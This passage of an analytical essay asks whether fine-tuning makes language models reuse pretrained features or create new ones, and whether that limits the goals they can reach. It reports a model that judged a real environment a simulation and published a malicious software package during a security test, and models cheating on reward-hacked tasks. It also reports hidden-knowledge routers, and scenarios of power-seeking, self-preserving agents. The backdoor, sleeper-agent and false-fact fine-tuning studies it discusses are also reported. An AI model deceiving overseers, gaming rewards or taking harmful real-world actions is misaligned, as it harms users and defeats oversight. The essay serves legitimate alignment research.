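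Images are a better candidate for an entirely new kind of input, because a model pretrained only on text has never processed one. To let the model process images, developers attach a vision encoder, a network that converts an image into a list of vectors. A projector turns those vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside the vectors for text tokens. The developers then fine-tune the language model on images with accompanying text.

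Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, adapted stage-wise diffing to study LLaVA-MORE, a model of this kind built on Llama 3.1 8B. They took SAEs for the language model, with about a million latents across all layers, and fine-tuned them on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 images with questions. They counted a latent as adapted if it was among the 25 per cent that had rotated most and was noticeably active when the model answered questions about images.

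About 5 per cent of the latents met both conditions. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, later applied the same rule to two more models and found about 20 per cent for PaliGemma 2 and 13 per cent for InternVL3.5. The rule always selects the quarter of latents that rotated most, however small their rotations, so these percentages mainly depend on how many of those latents are active on image questions and do not measure how much of the model changed. The models' SAEs were also of different types.

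The individual latents are more informative. To find those involved in spatial reasoning, Naghashyar and colleagues looked for adapted latents that became more active on questions about position. They kept only those that stayed active when they replaced the question with a neutral instruction to describe the scene. One of these latents seemed to represent "above". Removing its direction at the text tokens reduced accuracy on questions about that relation by 15.5 percentage points, but on general image questions by only 0.1 points. Removing the leading spatial latents in the three models Batra and colleagues studied reduced accuracy by an average of 10 to 15 points.

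These models therefore use the latents' directions to answer questions about images, but that does not make the features new. Every adapted latent began as a latent for text, where "above" is a common word. Naghashyar and colleagues do not count the latents that respond to visual properties with no textual precursor, which would require comparing the text that activated each latent before fine-tuning with what activates it afterwards. If a latent for the word "above" now responds to one object above another, it represents an old concept with a new kind of input. There would be much stronger evidence of a new concept if a latent for legal citations now responded to the texture of fur.

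They also changed the model and the text in a single step. In the sleeper agent control, new text alone rotated many latents, so some of the adapted latents may have rotated because the SAEs had to reconstruct questions about images. Batra and colleagues provide some evidence against this for the latents they selected, whose average activation fell when they changed only the image.

New features are most likely at the image tokens, which both teams left out of their main comparison. An SAE trained on text describes the activations there badly. Even the SAEs that Naghashyar and colleagues fine-tuned left 3.7 per cent of the variance unexplained at image tokens, compared with 0.5 per cent at text tokens. SAEs trained on image tokens rotated far from the language model's dictionary in the early layers but stayed close to it in later ones. This may be because the model first holds visual information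 in a separate form and then converts it into directions it already uses for text. If so, the early layers may contain new features even though the later layers mostly reuse old ones.

### Which of these cases contain something new

Most of the experiments support a new connection between old features, or an old feature with new inputs:

| Case | What the evidence supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
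| Sleeper agent that insults the user | A new connection between a tag and hostile behaviour | Whether the connection has its own direction |
| Insecure code in 2024 | A new connection between a year and a style of code | Whether the original model already used the direction |
| Backdoor from one constant vector | A shift along one direction on every input | Whether the model used that direction before |
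| False facts | A new belief about familiar subjects | Whether the belief has its own direction |
| Love of cats from numbers | A new connection between numbers and cats | Why the specific preference did not transfer |
| Questions about images | Old latents that rotated and respond to a new kind of input | Whether any have no precursor in text |

None of these experiments establishes that fine-tuning created a direction for a concept the base model lacked. The early layers of image models are the most promising place to look for such a direction.

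None of the researchers set out to measure whether a model could acquire a goal without already having the concepts to represent it. The sleeper agent is the closest case, since its scratchpad describes insulting the user as its true goal, but insults and hidden motives are common in ordinary text. A direct test would need a goal that depends on a concept researchers had first shown to be missing from the base model.

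## Does reuse of features limit the goals that fine-tuning can reach?

Without a direct test of that kind, the case for the reachability claim is an inference from comparisons that researchers made for other purposes. It needs four premises:

1. Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning find few new latents.
2. Latents capture the features that matter for behaviour.
3. A model's goals consist of its features in some combination.
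4. What fine-tuning did in these experiments shows what it can do in general.

If all four are true, the reachability claim follows. The counts support the claim that new latents are few, though crosscoders can both overcount and undercount them. Even if the counts were perfect, the rest of the argument would still need support.

### Whether latents capture what drives behaviour

The best reason to think that latents capture what matters is that researchers can use them to change a model's behaviour. Besides the experiments on GPT-4o's toxic persona, Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues, who found latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are strongly active on pretraining text in which people show those traits. Adding these latents to a chat model's activations produced the same traits in its answers.

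Chen and colleagues found directions for several character traits, including "evil". They broke the "evil" direction down into SAE latents for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are also active on pretraining text about those topics. Lu and colleagues found a direction with the AI assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. The base models have the same direction, and steering chat models away from the assistant end made them respond as if they were not AI assistants.

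All these results concern traits that people already have words for. They show that some latents matter, but the argument works only if everything important has a latent. A drive with no familiar name could be missing from the dictionary or could be among the many model-only latents that researchers could not interpret.

An important goal should be hard to miss if it is active all the time. It would affect many of the model's decisions, so its feature would be active often and strongly, and dictionaries are best at finding features like that.

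However, reinforcement learning may produce goals that are active only in certain situations. *RL creates split personas*, an essay on why well-behaved models sometimes cheat, proposes that training a model partly on tasks where cheating is rewarded makes cheating more acceptable to it, both in general and specifically in situations like those tasks. Other training then cancels most of the general change but leaves some of the specific one. The essay has no new experiments, and its author considers the idea far from proven. But if it is right, a crosscoder trained on web text and ordinary chats could easily miss what such training had added. Researchers could largely address this problem by also running both models on text from the reinforcement learning tasks.

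### Representing a goal and pursuing it

Whether goals consist of features depends on what a goal is. Marks and colleagues describe agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting in ways that bring about the preferred states, though they warn that agency has no well-established definition. By this standard, a model has a goal if it tends to choose actions for their expected outcome and changes its actions when there is a better way to reach that outcome.

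A model can represent a goal without having it. In one example, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with words about not revealing a secret goal. Claude continued that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that fine-tuning had encouraged this goal, and think the model chose a plausible secret for a fictional AI. Claude clearly had the concept of an AI that wants paperclips, but its answer is no evidence that it had been trying to make any.

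Still, the best argument that a model's features limit its goals is that a model can hardly pursue an outcome it can't distinguish from others. An online commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues compares a model trained on English with one trained only on text from an alien civilisation. The English model can predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma. If a developer lets its answers trigger commands on a computer, that prediction then affects what happens in the world. The alien model can't be used this way because its training text contained nothing about people.

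But the same features can serve very different goals. Suppose a model scores each possible answer by two features of the expected outcome, how pleased the user will be (p) and how well informed (q):

score = a × p + b × q

The features supply p and q. The weights a and b, which determine what the model pursues, are a separate matter. Take three possible answers, with invented values:

| Answer | p | q | Score if a = 1, b = 1 | Score if a = 1, b = 0 | Score if a = 0, b = 1 |
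|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | **0.9** |
| Tactful | 0.6 | 0.7 | **1.3** | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | **0.9** | 0.1 |

Three models could share the same two features but weight them differently when scoring possible answers, so that one is tactful, another flatters, and the third is blunt. A negative weight would even make a model avoid an outcome that another seeks. Real models may not calculate a score like this, but whatever they calculate, a list of their features doesn't show which ones they act on, or whether they seek or avoid what those features represent.

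Some goal-directed behaviour may not need a feature for the goal. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged. It might learn a simple mechanism, which they call a router, that switches between characters until one of them holds the user's attention. No character would have the goal of keeping the user engaged, but the model as a whole would behave as if it did.

They give a similar example for deception. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the model hides what it knows, but neither character is lying, so a latent for lying might never become active.

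Marks and colleagues expect a router to be simple, so its apparent goal should be easy to predict from the training. That would help auditors even if no feature represented the goal. A reader asked why routers could not be more sophisticated, and the reply was that the essay described only a few points on a spectrum. One reader suspected that careless reinforcement learning could produce a router by accident.

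Even if reusing features limits a model's goals, fine-tuning may still produce dangerous behaviour by changing the model's beliefs. *RL creates split personas* discusses an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It was on the real internet, but it convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The essay suggests that training had rewarded this conclusion, because a model in those tasks could gain nothing by deciding that its surroundings were real. If so, the dangerous behaviour required no new goal. The model was still trying to finish the task, and it used the ordinary concept of a simulation to justify how it did so.

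The most defensible link between goals and features is therefore a weak one, that a model needs some way to distinguish the outcomes it pursues from others. This isn't enough to show that reusing features limits the goals fine-tuning can reach, unless the base model's features allow only a few goals.

### How many goals a fixed set of features allows

The number is enormous if features can combine freely. Suppose a goal consists of five different features from a base model that has a million. The number of possible sets is

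1,000,000 × 999,999 × 999,998 × 999,997 × 999,996 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8 × 10²⁷

An auditor who could check a million sets of features per second would need about 260 trillion years to check them all. If only one in a billion sets made sense, checking just those would still take more than 200,000 years. The number of combinations would be even larger if features could have different or negative weights. A complete inventory of the base model's features would limit the possible goals in principle, but an auditor still wouldn't know what to look for.

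Most of these combinations may be hard to learn, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already groups traits together. In the discussion of the essay by Marks and colleagues, one reader imagines training a model on documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach. If developers then trained the model to like the beach, it would also become more likely to say that it likes football and Renaissance art. The personas behind emergent misalignment may be similar bundles of traits.

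If traits come in bundles, fine-tuning will usually reach far fewer goals than the count of possible combinations suggests. This reply is plausible, but it changes the argument, because the limit now comes from how training moves between combinations, and we can learn little about that from a list of features. The limit also applies only to what usually happens, since developers could overcome it by persistently rewarding an unusual combination.

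### From what fine-tuning did to what it can do

Generalising from past experiments would be reasonable if fine-tuning had a lasting tendency to reuse existing features. Marks and colleagues expect this tendency because a base model's ability to simulate characters with different goals is flexible and so easy to adapt. Developers also mostly train on conversations and reward behaviour that a helpful person might plausibly show, rather than, for example, strange text that controls a robot's joints.

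The essay cites some evidence that fine-tuning struggles to go beyond reusing existing features. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Developers scaled up post-training substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that their account became worse at predicting how assistants behave. They call this an intuition and report no measurements.

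The difficulty is that researchers have mainly studied fine-tuning that had no need of new concepts. Suppose we want to compare two hypotheses. Under a strict limit, fine-tuning can never create a feature. The alternative is that new features form, but only when the training needs them. Both predict few new latents after chat-tuning, since pretraining text already covers most of what a chat model has to do. They disagree about targets for which the base model has no concept. With some illustrative probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

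| Target | Chance of few new latents under a strict limit | Chance if features form when needed | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the limit, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat behaviour | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| Something with no pretrained concept | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

If the strict limit holds, the probability of finding few new latents is 0.9 instead of 1 because the tools sometimes report false new latents. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and it measures how strongly the result favours the first. Finding few new latents after chat-tuning is very weak evidence for the strict limit, while the same result after fine-tuning on an unfamiliar target would be fairly strong evidence.

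Testing more chat models wouldn't help much, because the results would not be independent. Ten independent results at 1.3 to 1 would combine to about 12 to 1, but if chat-tuning needs no new features in one model, it probably needs none in the others, for the same reason. The unfamiliar target wouldn't help much either without a better tool. If a crosscoder missed half the new features, the 0.2 in the table would rise to about 0.6, and the ratio would fall to 1.5 to 1. Researchers would also have to check that the model had learned the target, because failed fine-tuning would also leave few new latents.

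The probabilities are only useful if people commit to them before they see the results. A reader of the essay by Marks and colleagues objected that its view could have explained the opposite of much of its evidence. If training on insecure code had not made models malicious, Marks and colleagues could have said that careless programmers write most insecure code, so the model had correctly learned to imitate someone careless. A co-author replied that what matters is whether training makes malice more common. He added that the examples look worse than careless, and estimated that about a sixth of them remove access restrictions on files though nobody asked for that.

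Models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds begin to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. This is good evidence that fine-tuning often selects a kind of author the model already learned to imitate in pretraining. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning can also reach goals that pretraining did not prepare the model for.

There is also evidence that training can do more than elicit existing abilities. Marks and colleagues cite Donoway and colleagues, who fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles and found that the models seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. In the clearest example, Silver and colleagues (2017) started with randomly initialised networks, which had no pretrained concepts to reuse, and used reinforcement learning to make them superhuman at chess, shogi and Go without any human games.

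These networks had no features to reuse, while a language model does. That difference is a good reason to expect reuse when existing features work, but it doesn't explain why training couldn't create a feature when no existing one is good enough. Pretraining and fine-tuning both adjust the same weights by following gradients, and researchers have used crosscoders to observe features forming during pretraining. Anyone arguing for a strict limit would have to explain why features stop forming during fine-tuning.

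### How much training the evidence covers

One possible reason is that fine-tuning is simply too short. When developers began to scale up reinforcement learning in late 2024, it was such a small part of training that they could increase it 10 or even 100 times before doubling the total compute. Recent training runs are very different from the fine-tuning in most experiments on reuse:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Scale |
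|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B with linked colours | Predicting the last word of a passage | 2,000 passages in total |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Turning the base model into an assistant | No published figure |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks | $2.6 million; about 25,000 attempts per step |
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training for coding | More compute than pretraining |
| Composer 2.5 | Additional training and reinforcement learning | 85% of the total compute |

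The Composer models come from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for the previous version, using the same pretrained model. Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor's figure of 85 per cent of total compute for "additional training" would mean that the company used nearly six times as much compute as went into the base model. Some of that training may resemble pretraining, so 85 per cent is an upper limit on the share used for reinforcement learning.

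*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning in which the larger model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks per step. Together, the attempts in one step contain 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the 30 trillion used in pretraining, so 1,000 steps would add about a tenth as many tokens as pretraining. Each step has about 12 times as many attempts as the whole colour experiment had passages, and the attempts average more than 100,000 tokens each.

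The total compute used for reinforcement learning is an inflated measure of how much it changes a model, because much of it goes into generating and grading the model's attempts at tasks. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, generating the attempts accounted for 43.8 per cent of the cost, grading them for 12.7 per cent, and updating the weights for 43.5 per cent. If the split was similar for Composer 1.5, its post-training could have cost more than its pretraining even if less was spent on updating the weights.

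The training signal is also sparse. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit per attempt, so 25,000 attempts provide at most about three kilobytes. Xiaomi's graders also compare attempts with each other, which gives the model more to learn from, but still far less than the billions of tokens it generates. This supports the expectation that reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the model already has. The chess networks are a reason for caution, since they learned superhuman play from little more than the results of games against themselves.

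*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in different ways. With small budgets, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning could not make up for a weaker starting point. What reinforcement learning can achieve evidently depends on what pretraining provides. But the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, rising from 5 to 32 per cent for the 20M model. The experiment measured performance on problems, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning created new features.

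Composer 1.5 would be an ideal model to study with a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues expected to suit heavier fine-tuning. Cursor could first check that the crosscoder recovers planted features, then use it to compare Composer 1.5 with its base model. If the comparison turned up few new latents, this would be much better evidence of a limit on the goals fine-tuning can reach than another comparison of chat models.

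### Selecting a character or building a new agent

Researchers who accept that current fine-tuning mostly reuses features still disagree about the goals that heavier training would produce. In an essay, Marks and colleagues argue that a base model can simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than from alien drives. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter post about the essay, adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

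In the strictest version of this view, fine-tuning only changes the probabilities of characters the model already knows. Each training example makes the characters who would have written it more likely and the others less likely. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a claim this strong, partly because some features seem specific to chat models. They also expect that massively increasing post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character.

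In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which the user flips a coin to decide between a task that Claude likes and a harmful one that it dislikes. In one version, Claude made the coin favour the task it likes 88 per cent of the time and the harmful task 1 per cent of the time. The base model usually gave both sides about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. This could mean that the underlying model has acquired preferences of its own, or only that fine-tuning made the Assistant's traits more common in everything the model writes.

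Owain Evans, who studies how fine-tuning generalises, takes a similar position. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, his current guess is that most sophisticated agency in these models works through personas. But he thinks cheating on tasks may reveal some motivation to maximise reward that is not fully part of the assistant's character.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, agrees that relatively small amounts of reinforcement learning just pull out an existing persona, and thinks this is still largely true of current models. But he expects this to change with more training. Some valuable tasks, such as running a company, require a model to influence the world over long periods. Pursuing distant goals consistently helps with these tasks, so enough training on them would probably produce coherent agents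 with long-term goals. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe from this route at 20 to 25 per cent, compared with 10 to 15 per cent from accidentally selecting a bad persona. He still considers it the most concerning possibility, though he thinks we have yet to meaningfully encounter it.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning that is good at achieving outcomes, because it rewards outcomes. The character that earlier training produced can drift substantially in the process.

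*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop, describes this drift step by step. A commenter who quotes it in the discussion of Marks and colleagues' essay explains that the training gradually distorts the assistant's character rather than replacing it with another. The model might come to understand "honest" in a way that permits convenient falsehoods, or decide that being helpful matters more. It might first gather resources to help its users, then stop checking whether this helps them, and eventually gather resources for their own sake. Someone speaking for the essay summarised this as a character that descends from the original Assistant but is less and less like anyone in the pretraining text, and asked whether that was right.

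The goals in these predictions all appear many times in a base model's training data. Hubinger worries about models that seek power and resources and try to preserve themselves. The drives in *AI 2027* include gaining knowledge, gaining power and writing code that works. The reachability claim could therefore be true without ruling out the outcomes that worry people most.

Fine-tuning that selects an existing character isn't limited to characters in the training text either. Hubinger points out that a base model can simulate its best prediction of how a real superintelligent AI would behave. A weak model would do this badly, so training would favour other characters, but training may begin to favour this one as models improve. The character would still count as one from pretraining, although no such AI has ever written anything and nobody can check in advance what the model's prediction contains.

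A strict limit would matter more for goals that people have no words for. Marks and colleagues suggest that models might become less like human characters if developers trained them on data that people never experience directly, such as genomes or readings from industrial sensors, or trained them to operate equipment in hundreds of factories at once. Auditors would most want to rely on an inventory of features in such cases, but there is also the least evidence that it would be complete.

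### Cheap goals and expensive goals

Pretrained features could make some goals much easier to reach than others without setting a strict limit. A participant in the discussion of Marks and colleagues describes a base model as containing a space of possible authors. Some are close to the model's current behaviour, meaning that gradient descent can reach them with small changes to the weights. Some are also simpler or more common in the training text. On this view, fine-tuning moves the model to the closest and most common author who fits the new data. Emergent misalignment would then occur because malicious authors are the easiest to reach among those who give bad advice.

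Another participant suggests measuring the required training in bits of evidence, arguing that fine-tuning with the right settings approximates Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a new character is twice as likely as the current one to produce each training example, so each example provides one bit. If the new character starts out 1,000 times less likely than the current one, about 10 examples make the two equally likely, and if it starts out a billion times less likely, it takes about 30.

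By the same arithmetic, an ideal learner would need only about 93 such examples to pick out any one of the 8 × 10²⁷ sets of five features, if all the sets were equally likely at first. The large number of possible sets is therefore no protection by itself. Real training is much less efficient, and ordinary data rarely separates one set so sharply from all the others. But training on millions of attempts can make up for a great deal of inefficiency.

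In this calculation, a strict limit means that a goal needing a new feature has a probability of exactly zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. In the middle view, the goal has a small probability or requires a large change in the weights, so enough training can reach it. Under this view, a model would reuse its features in nearly all the experiments done so far, and would form new ones when reuse became harder than building something else.

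Researchers could test the two views by varying the amount of training. Nadaf's experiment, in which removing a persona subspace during fine-tuning prevented a model from learning harmful advice, would be a good starting point. If the subspace supplied something that training cannot replace, the model should never learn the advice, however long the training lasts. If the subspace only made the advice easier to learn, the model should eventually learn it another way, and a crosscoder might find the features it used instead.

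A similar experiment could use a series of goals that depend on concepts further and further from anything in the pretraining text. If the middle view is right, the number of examples needed would rise steadily along the series, and new latents would appear towards the end. If there is a strict limit, training would fail beyond some point in the series, however many examples were used.
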